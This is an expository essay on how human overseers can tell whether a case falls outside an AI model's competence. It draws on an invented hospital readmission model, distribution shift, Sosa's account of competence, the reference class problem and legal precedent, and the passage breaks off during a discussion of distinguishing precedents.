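# How Human Overseers Can Judge Whether a Case Falls Outside a Model's Competence

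## What it means for a case to lie outside a model's competence

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch its outputs and step in when it is likely to do harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into layers. Developers track performance over days or weeks and retrain the system when performance drops. Compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. People at the point of use check individual outputs as they arrive, like a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. The overseer is the person who does this checking and decides whether to rely on the model's output in a particular case. A deployment case is a real case on which people use the model, as opposed to a training or test example.

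The least demanding requirement that Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight is handover, where a human takes over because the system has failed or reached the boundary of its competence. The overseer therefore needs some way to tell where that boundary is. Competence here means a model's ability to get cases of a certain kind right, under stated conditions, reliably enough for the intended use. The usual evidence for it is the model's record, meaning the past cases in which someone has checked its outputs against the truth. Even a long, good record may give no reason to trust the model on the case at hand.

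### One model and four patients

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to predict whether a discharged patient will return within 30 days. The model uses six facts from the patient's file: age, main diagnosis, length of stay, whether the patient came in as an emergency, the number of hospital stays in the past year, and the haemoglobin level at discharge. It labels each patient high risk or low risk, and a nurse visits high-risk patients in their first week at home. The developers trained it on patients aged 18 to 90. The hospital checked a year of labels against what happened and found that 80% were right. About a third of the patients had returned, so labelling every patient low risk would have been right only about 67% of the time.

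The overseer is the ward doctor who signs the discharge. She can accept the label, override it by substituting her own decision, or defer by sending the case to human review.

Patient A is 64 and was in the hospital for four days with pneumonia. The training data include thousands of patients like him.

Patient B is 97. The training data include nobody over 90, so she is an out-of-distribution (OOD) case, one unlike the training cases. The hospital later followed up 200 patients over 90, and the labels were right for 158 of them (79%). In this hospital, risk keeps rising with age after 90 much as it does before.

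Patient C is 58, with a chest infection, five days in hospital and one earlier stay in the past year. Nothing in the model's six inputs sets him apart, but his earlier stay was for a heart transplant last month. He takes drugs that suppress his immune system, so a chest infection is more dangerous for him than for Patient A. The model has no field for the transplant or the drugs, though a single missing fact can decide a case.

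The model made an ordinary mistake with Patient D. It labelled him low risk, but he was readmitted nine days later. He resembles Patient A in every respect, including those missing from the model's data.

| | Inside the model's competence | Outside the model's competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** (like the training cases on the six facts) | Patient A, and also Patient D, whose label was wrong | Patient C |
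| **Unfamiliar** | Patient B | A six-year-old from the children's ward |

Patient D is listed in the table as within the model's competence, even though the model got his case wrong, because a model that gets 80 in 100 such patients right still gets 20 wrong, and he is one of the 20. If something had set him apart beforehand, he would belong to a different kind of patient, and the doctor could ask how often the model is right about that kind.

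In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) instead define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, which puts Patient D outside. Engineers can use that definition when they test on images with known answers, but a ward doctor can't, because she would need to know the answer first.

Measurements by Guérin and colleagues show that a network can still be right about many inputs that differ from its training data. One of their networks correctly named the object in 93.7% of a set of small test photographs. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the photographs were brightened by one step, then to 55.2% and 37.9% with the next two steps. Guérin and colleagues find no clear threshold for calling the pictures out of distribution, but if the slightly brightened ones count, the network still got four in five of them right.

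A model can also be wrong on familiar cases. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect sorter, which threw out every unfamiliar image and kept every familiar one. In 18 of their set-ups, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object for which the network had no label, so every answer on them had to be wrong. The sorter still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors in those set-ups, and the missed errors were all on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were ones that had been altered, for example by blurring or brightening.

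The problem is worse than with the readmission model and the six-year-old when none of the labels a model can give is correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs that has to label an airplane. The readmission model can give a correct label, since the child will either come back within 30 days or not, but it has no good basis for picking it.

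Some engineers would rather merge the two ideas. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and redefines it by whether one can rely on the model's predictions. This makes some sense, since reliance is what people ultimately care about, but it gives up a separate measure of unfamiliarity, which the doctor can use. She can see immediately that Patient B is 97, whereas it took 200 follow-ups to learn whether the model works well at that age. Software can also detect unfamiliar inputs, and a check on the six facts would flag Patient B but not Patient C.

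### Distribution shift

The training distribution describes how often each combination of the six facts occurs in the population the training cases came from, and how often each combination goes with a return to hospital. Statisticians write it P(X, Y), where X is the inputs and Y is the outcome. Distribution shift is a difference between the training cases and the cases the model now receives. P(X, Y) equals P(X) times P(Y|X), where P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome given the inputs. It also equals P(Y) times P(X|Y). In the standard kinds of shift, one factor in one of these products changes and the other stays the same.

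Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and applied to older ones. A hospital's own decisions can also cause covariate shift. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) considers a readmission model that uses length of stay, which depends on how readily the hospital discharges patients. If the discharge policy changes, the inputs shift even though the hospital is treating the same kinds of patients.

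Whether such a shift harms the model's predictions depends on the model's form. If the model can represent the true relation between inputs and risk, training can recover that relation wherever the patients cluster. Usually the model cannot represent it, so training produces an approximation that fits the training patients but may fit badly for patients unlike them. The hospital was fortunate that the approximation held for Patient B, who was seven years older than the oldest training patient.

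Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each outcome is, while the people with a given outcome look the same as before. Butler and colleagues mention hospitals where disease rates differ but symptoms do not. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reserves the term for problems where the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Hospital readmission fits this definition poorly, because it does not produce inputs such as age and diagnosis, which come before it.

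A case that looks familiar can still lie outside a model's competence if the condition the model predicts has become more common since training. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever and 20% of patients without flu do. When 5% of arrivals have flu, the chance that a feverish patient has it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. In an epidemic, when 30% have flu, that chance rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. A model that learned its probabilities before the epidemic will therefore estimate far too low a chance of flu for every feverish patient.

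Concept shift is a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. Butler and colleagues point to revised treatment protocols. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* takes its instance from chest X-rays, where certain hazy patches that once went down as bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, go down as COVID-19. (Butler and colleagues also list a fourth kind, where new imaging equipment makes the same disease look different. The other survey's definition of concept shift covers that too.)

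*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes a less visible cause, in which unrecorded factors that affect the outcome become more or less common. Suppose the invented hospital opens a transplant unit. Patients like C used to be one in several thousand and are now one in twenty. The six facts look the same as before, but the risk associated with them has risen.

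Butler and colleagues say that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change together, and that the same statistical pattern can have quite different causes. They imagine a sepsis model that does well at the hospital that built it and badly at another. The inputs differ between the two sites, so the investigators apply the standard correction, which gives more weight to the training cases that resemble the new ones, but it barely helps. They then discover that the second hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, and that the fix is to calibrate the measurements.

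Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, makes the point more generally. He calls a distribution shift "merely a symptom" of changes in how data are produced, and suggests asking whom a task is meant for, when and where it takes place, and how the result is measured. These questions help overseers because a ward doctor who can't estimate P(Y|X) still knows when the monitors are new.

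Shift is a property of groups, though, and she has one patient. Patient C can turn up in a hospital where nothing has shifted. The training data may even have included a few transplant patients, but too few to affect the formula. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. That two-point drop could occur if accuracy held steady for 95% of the patients and fell from 85% to 45% for the other 5%, so a small drop in average accuracy is little assurance that the model works for a particular patient.

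### Seat, shape and situation

An accuracy figure does not specify the conditions it depends on. Those conditions are central to the account of competence that the philosopher Ernest Sosa (2008) gives in *Knowing full well*. He developed it to explain what knowledge is, and he begins with archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt only if it hits because of the skill. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust pushes it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target thanks to the second gust rather than the archer's skill. Sosa allows that thermostats and bridges also perform well or badly, without having reasons for what they do, so one can apply the account to a prediction model without treating the model as a person.

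Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. A review of his textbook *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses driving to explain the three parts of a competence. The seat is the ability based in the driver's brain, nerves and body, which she keeps even when asleep or drunk. The shape is her present condition, such as whether she is awake and sober. The situation is the road, its surface and the light. She has the complete competence to drive well only when all three are in order.

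A model also has a seat, a shape and a situation. Its seat is the formula that training produced. Its shape is the state of the running system, including whether haemoglobin arrives in the units the formula expects. Its situation is the hospital and the patient. For Patient A, all three are fine. For Patient C, the seat and the shape are fine but the situation is wrong, as when a sober and skilful driver comes to black ice that looks like wet road. If the laboratory changed its units overnight, the shape would be wrong for every patient on the ward, including Patient A.

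According to Sosa, a community decides which conditions count, based on what it cares about. As the review puts it, nobody tests drivers underwater after a gallon of wine. The limits of a competence are therefore partly a choice. The readmission model may be competent to decide who gets a nurse's visit, where an error means a wasted trip or a missed check, but not to decide who may go home at all.

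Sosa also holds that performers need not check everything. A basketball player in a lit gymnasium has to know how far away the basket is, but she need not know that the lights will stay on. Sosa calls the lights a background condition, meaning that they must stay on but she may take this for granted without negligence. The reviewer asks what makes the lights a background condition when the distance is not, and doubts that Sosa's answer fits with the role he gives to a community's values.

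The same line is hard to draw on a ward. A doctor who has only the six facts may probably assume that a patient has not just had a transplant, since transplants are rare and she can't search for every rare event. She may no longer assume this once the transplant is recorded in the notes on her desk.

### Choosing which shots to take

An archer in a competition must shoot when her turn comes, but Sosa's huntress, Diana, also chooses which shots to take, so one can judge each shot for both marksmanship and selection. Sosa calls a shot meta-apt when it takes an appropriate risk through skill at judging risk. A meta-apt shot can still miss. Diana can also shoot in a storm after drinking and hit through skill, because she is just sober enough and the wind happens to drop. That shot is apt, because it succeeds through skill, but it is badly chosen. The best kind of shot, which Sosa calls fully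 apt, succeeds through skill partly because Diana judged the risk correctly.

Holding back from a shot is also a performance, and an archer can do it badly. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (Marshall, 2016), Sosa describes the broader aim as making the attempt if, and only if, it would be apt. An archer who shot only at targets a foot away would hardly ever miss, but Sosa calls that an unimpressive competence.

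Like the competition archer, the readmission model does not choose its shots. Given six facts, it returns a label whether the patient is 64, 97 or six years old, and it cannot abstain. The doctor has to choose which cases to use it for, which takes a second-order judgement. Before she forms a view on whether Patient C will come back, she has to judge whether the model is in a position to predict it.

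On this view, she can choose well even when the label is wrong, as she did when she relied on the model for Patient D. She would have chosen badly if she had accepted Patient B's label before anyone had followed up patients over 90 and with no other reason to trust it, even though the model would have performed competently. If she deferred every patient who differed at all from the training cases, she would be too cautious, like an archer who shoots only from one foot away.

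The comparison is imperfect. Diana knows her own skill from years of shooting, while the doctor knows the model only through its record and what the developers tell her. Diana can also choose not to shoot, but Patient C needs a decision, so a colleague has to make it if the doctor defers. A case outside the model's competence may also be outside a human's. A transplant physician would very likely do better than the model on Patient C, but if a patient has a disease that nobody in the hospital has treated, there may be no one to hand the case to who would do better than the model.

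### Right by luck

Suppose the six-year-old's file goes through the model by mistake. The formula lowers the estimated risk for younger patients, and for a six-year-old it lowers it far too much. But the children's laboratory happens to report haemoglobin in different units, so the formula treats a normal figure as severe anaemia and raises the estimate again. The two errors roughly cancel. The model labels the child high risk, and the label proves correct when the child returns to hospital within a week.

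This case is like that of the arrow with the two gusts. The child falls within the model's scope under Guérin and colleagues' definition, because the output matches the truth, but outside the model's competence under Sosa's, because the output is accurate without being apt.

Even though the child got the nurse's visit, it matters whether the model was right through competence or luck, because the ward doctor has to decide when she has the label but not yet the outcome. She can have grounds for thinking the model competent with a patient like this, but not for expecting two errors to cancel. Sosa argues instead that success through competence is better, as a performance, than success through luck, though that probably won't persuade a ward doctor. He is responding to Plato's version of the worry that a good outcome is all anyone should want, in which a true belief about where the town of Larissa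 lies gets a traveller there as well as knowledge would.

A person's surroundings can also make a correct judgment lucky. Sosa discusses a person who looks at a real barn, close up and in good light, in a district full of fake barn fronts. Her belief is apt, but she has judged the risk badly, since she could easily have been looking at a fake. The same problem arises if Patient A is on a ward where half the beds hold transplant patients and the notes are missing. The model's label for him is as good as before, but a doctor who accepts it has chosen badly, because she would have accepted the label for a transplant patient too.

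A model's record includes predictions that were correct by luck, and sometimes there are many of them. Suppose a model labels all 20 children in a group low risk, and 17 of them stay at home, because most children do. The model is right 85% of the time, which is better than its accuracy with adults, but it has not distinguished between the children. Labeling every child low risk without looking at their data would have been just as accurate. The three children who needed a visit did not get one.

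Patient B's label was correct for the same reason as Patient A's. The relation between the six facts and the risk still holds at 97, even though nobody built the model for people that old. One correct label could not have shown this, since it could have been luck. The 200 follow-ups come much closer to showing it, because the model was right for 158 of those patients. About 80 of the 200 returned to hospital, so the stamp would have been right for only about 120.

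## Which past cases count as evidence about a new one

The ward doctor trusted the model with Patient B because of its record with patients over 90, but she could have used its record with a different group. Patient B is also a woman and, suppose, an emergency admission who lives alone, and the model may have done better or worse with each of those groups. A reference class is the group of past cases whose frequencies someone uses to estimate a probability for a new one. Every patient belongs to many such groups, and nothing on the chart shows which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

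### An Englishman with tuberculosis

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866, later revised). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people who try it, and benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is English and has consumption. We can't tell from these two figures whether he should go, because both could be true whether English consumptives nearly all die there or nearly all recover. If they nearly all die, consumptives from other countries could still keep the benefit rate for consumptives high. If they nearly all recover, there could be too few of them to improve the figure for the English.

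Venn thought that anyone who had to choose would judge by the state of Smith's lungs, since it probably matters more to his health than his birthplace does. But we know that from medicine, not from the statistics.

An insurance office could use either figure, because it only has to be right on average, while the doctor has to decide about one patient. The office could charge Smith as an Englishman or as a consumptive, and over thousands of customers the premiums would cover the claims, as long as the mix of customers stayed the same. Venn saw that it wouldn't, because consumptives would soon learn to ask for the cheaper rate.

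Choosing between two classes is easier when one contains the other, as the class of women contains women over 90. Venn advised widening the class by dropping one attribute at a time, and stopping when the extra cases no longer make up for the loss of resemblance. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known version of this rule, which is to use the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. The rule doesn't rank classes that only overlap, such as English people and people with consumption. Reichenbach held that in such cases one should draw no conclusion until someone has collected data on the people who belong to both.

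Raw counts sometimes contain information that percentages leave out. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger about 1,000 people at a rodeo, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the crowd are Boy Scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether one classes him as a spectator, a Scout or a Canadian. Roth and Tolbert treat the question as open, but the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine of the ten people who paid are Scouts, so at least one of the two Canadians who paid must be a Scout, and that can only be Alfred. Counts will rarely settle a case this way, but the possibility is a reason for overseers to ask for them.

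### What "92% accurate" leaves out

Another invented model, at a larger hospital, predicts whether a patient will need intensive care within two days. The hospital has checked 10,000 predictions, and 800 were wrong. The staff say the model is 92% accurate. Their claim is about those 10,000 patients in that hospital over that period, which are its reference class, though the staff don't mention the class when they state the figure.

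Suppose someone goes back through the record and counts the errors in two smaller groups.

| Reference class | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checked patients | 800 of 10,000 | 8% | about 7.5 to 8.5% |
| Patients over 90 | 6 of 60 | 10% | about 5 to 20% |
| Recent transplant patients | 2 of 5 | 40% | about 12 to 77% |

The interval contains every true error rate p that fits reasonably well with x errors in n cases, in the sense that

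|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Intervals built this way, called Wilson intervals, contain the true rate about 95% of the time. They account only for chance in which patients turned up, so they don't cover changes since then, such as new monitors on the ward.

For a patient of 93, the 10% error rate is higher than the 8%, but the interval includes 8%, so the model may do just as well with the very old as with everyone else. The transplant figure is more worrying, though a model with a true error rate of 8% would still make two or more errors in five cases about 5% of the time. The hospital has reason to suspect that the model does worse with transplant patients, but five cases give only a rough estimate of its error rate.

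Even if the model had been wrong about all five transplant patients, there would have been 803 errors instead of 800, and the staff would still say 92%.

So narrowing the class makes the past cases more relevant but the estimate less precise. To measure an error rate near 40% to within five points, the hospital would need about 370 transplant patients. They account for five in every 10,000 predictions, so it would have to check about 740,000. And if the next transplant patient is also 93, the record may contain nobody like him. He would then be in John Smith's position, belonging to one class at 10% and another at 40%, with no data on people in both.

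Statisticians often compromise by treating the large class's record as a number of extra cases in the small one. Suppose the general record counts as 20 additional transplant patients with an 8% error rate, which adds 1.6 errors. The estimate is then (2 + 1.6)/(5 + 20), or about 14%. If the general record counts as only five patients, the estimate is 24%, and if it counts as 100, the estimate is under 10%. This is a sensible way to use all the data, but it replaces the choice between classes with a choice of weight. The right weight depends on how similar transplant patients are to other patients for this model, and five cases are too few to show that.

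### Whether another meaning of probability would help

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as frequency.

1. An account of probability should explain why probabilities are a good guide to belief and action.
2. To do that, it has to tie probabilities to something beyond the rules of arithmetic they obey.
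3. Whatever it ties them to, the resulting number depends on how one classifies the event.
4. The same event fits several classifications, and these can give different numbers.
5. Some versions of each account avoid this, but only by cutting the tie, and then they no longer explain why probability should guide anyone.

The conclusion is that any account informative enough to be useful has a reference class problem of its own.

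The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Hájek defends one interpretation of probability at a time. The premise holds most obviously for the frequency view. On the classical view, which goes back to Laplace, a probability is the number of favourable possibilities divided by the number of equally possible ones, so it depends on how one lists the possibilities. Rolling a six has a probability of one-sixth if one lists all six faces of the die, but one-half if one lists only "six" and "not six". On the logical view, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, which varies with the evidence one includes and the language one states it in. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce a result, and a single hospital admission is an instance of many set-ups.

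The remaining option is to treat probabilities as degrees of belief. A strict subjectivist requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. This avoids the reference class problem, but it allows a doctor to believe that the model has a 1% chance of being wrong about her patient, or a 90% chance, as long as her other beliefs are consistent with it. If the subjectivist adds that beliefs should follow known frequencies, the doctor has to decide which frequencies to use, which is the reference class problem again. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point against the philosopher Fuller, arguing that calling the probability of a single case a credence, or degree of belief, leaves open which objective facts should constrain it.

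Hájek uses the term "no-theory theories" for the versions that escape. A strict subjectivist could reject his first premise and reply that consistency is the only guidance probability was meant to give. That position is coherent, but it is little use to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because almost any opinion she starts with will pass the test of consistency.

Hájek thinks part of the problem goes away if every probability is really conditional. The model then has one chance of being wrong about this patient given that he is over 90, another given that he has had a transplant, and so on. These chances don't contradict each other, and none of them is *the* chance that the model is wrong about him. Someone making a decision still has to choose which one to use, and Hájek is pessimistic about any general rule for choosing, including Reichenbach's.

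### Whether machine learning can choose the class

Roth and Tolbert think that a model trained on thousands of records still has this problem, because training only automates the search for past patients who resemble the new one. But they distinguish the problem for one person from the problem for a model that makes many predictions, and argue that large numbers make the model's problem much smaller.

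Suppose two readmission models are about equally accurate, but for 500 of 10,000 patients, the first predicts an average risk of 30% and the second predicts 10%. The hospital finds that 110 of the 500, or 22%, were readmitted, so the first model's average was eight points too high and the second's was twelve points too low. Because the averages were twenty points apart, at least one had to be off by ten points or more, whatever the actual rate. The hospital can now add twelve points to the second model's predictions for these patients. This reduces that model's mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a return, 0 for no return). The hospital then repeats the process with the next large group on which the models disagree. Since the squared error can't fall below zero, the process has to end, and by then the models seldom disagree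 by much.

Roth and Tolbert give an example in which two fairly accurate models end up within five points of each other for 95% of people. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 checked cases, which is modest for a large health system.

This result answers the worry that equally good models might treat large numbers of people in arbitrarily different ways. Roth and Tolbert say it doesn't solve the problem for an individual. The patient on the ward may be one of the remaining 5%. The method also needs large groups. With the settings in their illustration, a group on which the models disagree has to contain at least 2.5% of the patients, but recent transplant patients make up only 0.05% of the invented intensive-care record. If neither model has a field for transplants, both may also give Patient C the same wrong answer.

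If an overseer has two models and they disagree about her patient, she can ask what happened to past patients on whom they disagreed in the same direction. Those patients are a reference class worth considering, and the hospital can look up their outcomes.

Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, is more hopeful about the models themselves. Each feature in a dataset can be a condition for belonging to a class, so a network that takes in thousands of features starts with a very narrow class. In ordinary statistics this leads to overfitting, where a model with many features and few cases fits the accidents of its sample and predicts new cases badly. Yet some very large networks fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Buchholz thinks this is because the usual training method, which adjusts the network in small steps to reduce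 its errors, tends to settle on simple solutions that give irrelevant features little or no weight. Such a network would use a class that is narrow, draws on enough data to be reliable, and depends only on relevant features.

He limits the claim to certain prediction tasks with large amounts of detailed data, such as classifying images. Training has to reach the lowest possible error, the new cases have to come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the network must not be vulnerable to slight changes in its input. An overseer worried about an unusual patient often doubts whether these conditions hold.

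Roth and Tolbert reject Buchholz's argument in a footnote. They point out that equally accurate networks often disagree about the same people, which is hard to explain if training finds the right class for each person. The objection is strong for single cases. Two networks that are each right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question can disagree on as many as one case in ten. Even if Buchholz is right that large networks get around the trade-off on average, the overseer would still not know which network to believe about her patient. The 95% is also an average over a reference class, the test cases.

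Many models give a probability instead of a label, and developers often check whether it is calibrated. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the people who get a score of 80% turn out to have the outcome. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects to a common claim in work on fairness that a score calibrated within each racial group, say, "means the same thing" for every individual. She imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8, standing for 80%, to people in eight equally large groups, which differ by race, age and sex. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has that score. Among people with a score of 8, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. So although the algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, Emily's chance could be 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which group she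 is compared with.

Hu calls it a reference class fallacy to read the score as Emily's own probability just because it is calibrated in some group she belongs to. Calibration in more groups helps, but Hu argues that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every group, because the people an imperfect one gets wrong can always be counted as a group. This matters less in practice than it seems to, because nobody can pick out that group until the outcomes are known, just as nothing set Patient D apart beforehand. The overseer needs the score to be calibrated in the groups she can recognise in advance. But Emily's sex defines such a group, so Hu's main objection stands. If a patient has a score of 30% and a recent transplant, it is worth finding out whether anyone has checked the score on transplant patients.

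### Choosing a class in an argument

Outside medicine, the best-known advice on reference classes comes from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Their 1993 article on business forecasts describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school course on decision making. Everyone on the team guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, and he said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished after eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo call a forecast based on the details of the project the inside view, and one based on the results of similar projects the outside view. They recommend the outside view because people who plan from the details tend to overlook the many ways things can go wrong.

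The advice works well when everyone agrees on what counts as similar. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2010 that people use the outside view to end arguments about anything really new. Each side picks a class that favours it and declares the matter settled, which some people call reference class tennis. On a ward, for example, the company that sold the intensive-care model might cite the 10,000 patients and a sceptical doctor might cite the five, and neither would be saying anything false. It would help to agree on the class before looking up its error rate, though they would still need a reason for choosing that class.

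Courts have faced this question in sentencing. In December 1991, officers at Kennedy Airport in New York arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427.7 grams of heroin. The evidence in *United States v. Shonubi* showed that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount of heroin from all eight. The court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, for a total of about 3.4 kilograms. An appeals court rejected this estimate for lack of "specific evidence". The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, then estimated the amounts from the seven earlier trips using data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips. The appeals court rejected that too. Weinstein then sentenced Shonubi on the 427.7 grams alone, but made clear that he thought the appeals court was wrong.

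The court compared Shonubi with 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at Kennedy Airport, but it could have used smugglers of any nationality there, or Nigerian smugglers at every airport. Critics pointed out that Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, so he belonged to that class too. Officers had caught all 117 smugglers, while Shonubi had got through seven times. If big loads are easier to find, the data would overstate what he carried on those trips. A hospital's record of a model's past predictions can mislead in the same way if staff mostly check the ones that looked doubtful.

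Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, defends the appeals court. He argues that narrowing a class to fit the individual has no natural stopping point until the class contains one member and there are no statistics left. His main argument, though, is that a legal system that respects personal autonomy holds people responsible for what they have done, not for what others like them have done. One of the appeals judges explained that the court had used "specific evidence" to mean such things as Shonubi's own admissions and drug records. The legal scholars on the other side, including David Kaye and Frederick Schauer, reply that evidence about an individual also depends on generalisations, that statistics about a class can be more accurate, and that statistics at least give some idea of the error rate.

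The argument from autonomy is weaker on a hospital ward, because predicting a patient's readmission doesn't involve blaming anyone. The point about accuracy still applies, and it is a reason to object when a doctor trusts her own impression of a patient over a forecast with a good track record without knowing how often her impressions are right.

Several people have tried to replace the choice of class with a test. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed dividing a class by every feature known to change the probability, and no others, then using the broadest class that is left. Mark Colyvan and colleagues applied a similar idea to Shonubi. They accept a class if adding another condition wouldn't change the estimate much, but checking this requires data on the narrower class. James Franklin suggested starting with every available feature and using a statistical procedure to discard the ones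 that don't help. Edward Cheng suggested treating each choice of class as a statistical model and picking the one with the lowest score on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Buchholz objects that when many features matter and there are few cases, both Franklin's and Cheng's methods either overfit or discard features that matter.

We can apply Cheng's test to the intensive-care model. The AIC is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of rates to estimate and L is the probability of the observed results under the best-fitting rates. A lower AIC is better. Giving patients over 90 their own error rate lowers the −2 ln L term by 0.3 but raises the 2k term by 2, so they stay in the general class. Giving transplant patients their own rate lowers the first term by 3.9 and raises the second by 2, so they become a separate class, based on data from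 only five people.

That answer is fragile, even though it seems right. The Bayesian information criterion, which is about as widely used, adds a penalty for each extra rate equal to the natural logarithm of the number of cases. Here the penalty is 9.2, large enough that the criterion groups the transplant patients with everyone else. The AIC will also separate about one irrelevant group in six by chance when the groups are reasonably large, so a hospital that tried 50 such groups could expect it to separate about eight of them.

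Neither criterion uses what a doctor knows about the drugs that transplant patients take. That knowledge gives the doctor a reason to set transplant patients apart, even if the hospital has seen only one of them. Venn relied on the same sort of knowledge when he gave more weight to the condition of Smith's lungs than to his birthplace.

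## When a difference justifies setting past cases aside

A doctor's knowledge of a patient's drugs can justify setting that patient apart from those in a model's record. But any two patients differ in hundreds of ways, so a doctor who is allowed to cite any difference can set aside every record. Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States have a similar problem. They must follow an earlier decision, or precedent, if the new case is the same in all relevant respects, but no two cases are the same in every respect. When a court declines to follow a precedent because of a relevant difference, lawyers say it distinguishes the precedent.

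### Follow or distinguish

Most lawsuits create no precedent, because the parties disagree only about what happened. A precedent arises when the parties disagree about the law and the court settles the question with a ruling, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*. Later courts have to deal with the ruling only if the facts of their own cases fall under it, so the ruling determines the precedent's scope.

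*Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an entry by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example about trusts. A trustee, who manages property on behalf of a beneficiary, wrongfully gives some of it to someone whom we can call Anna. The beneficiary sues to get it back, arguing that Anna received trust property, that the transfer was a breach of trust, and that Anna paid nothing. Anna replies that the trustee had legal title and the power to transfer the property, and that she knew nothing of the breach. The court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must return it.

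Later Beth receives trust property in the same way and also pays nothing, but she has since used it as security for a loan. The ruling in Anna's case covers Beth's, so the court can't ignore it. The court can still let Beth keep the property by ruling that a recipient may keep it if the three conditions hold and she has also relied on the gift to her disadvantage. The beneficiary can then claim the property's value from the trustee.

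The later court must therefore follow the precedent or distinguish it. To meet the formal requirements for distinguishing, its ruling must keep every condition of the earlier one, add at least one more, and still support the earlier result. The court could distinguish Beth's case because of her loan, since Anna had not borrowed against the property and would still have to return it, but not because of Beth's good faith, since Anna also acted in good faith and lost.

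These limits are weak by themselves. Suppose Anna received her property in 2015, and a judge rules that a recipient has to return the property only if the transfer took place before 2020. This ruling keeps the three conditions, adds a fourth and supports the result in Anna's case, but it leaves the precedent with almost no effect on future cases. A court also needs a reason why the difference matters.

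It can be hard to say what a ruling covers. In a 1932 case, a woman became ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The manufacturer was liable to her even though she had no contract with it. The ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that can cause injury if made carelessly. If a badly made stepladder later injures someone, the ginger beer case is a precedent under the last two descriptions but not the first two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers decide how general a description to use by reading the whole judgment, especially the court's reasons, and sometimes even that doesn't settle it.

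### Ranking reasons

The philosopher John Horty, drawing on Lamond's work, developed a formal account of precedent called the reason model. In this model, a case consists of factors, an outcome, and the court's reason for that outcome. Factors are legally relevant facts that each favour one side, and the reason is a set of factors that favour the winner. By deciding the case, the court ranks that reason above every set of opposing factors in the case. A later court may decide as it likes, provided it doesn't reverse an earlier court's ranking.

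Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates this with animals on aeroplanes. An airline refuses to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile on board. The crocodile is restrained by a leash or cage, which favours the passenger, but it is a safety or hygiene risk, which favours the airline. The court rules that the risk justified the refusal and that the airline did not discriminate, so risk now outranks restraint. The airline then refuses a passenger whose dog is also restrained and also a risk, but is her assistance animal. The court can't rely on the restraint to rule for her, because it ranked restraint below risk in the crocodile case. It may still rule for her on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, a factor that was absent from the crocodile case.

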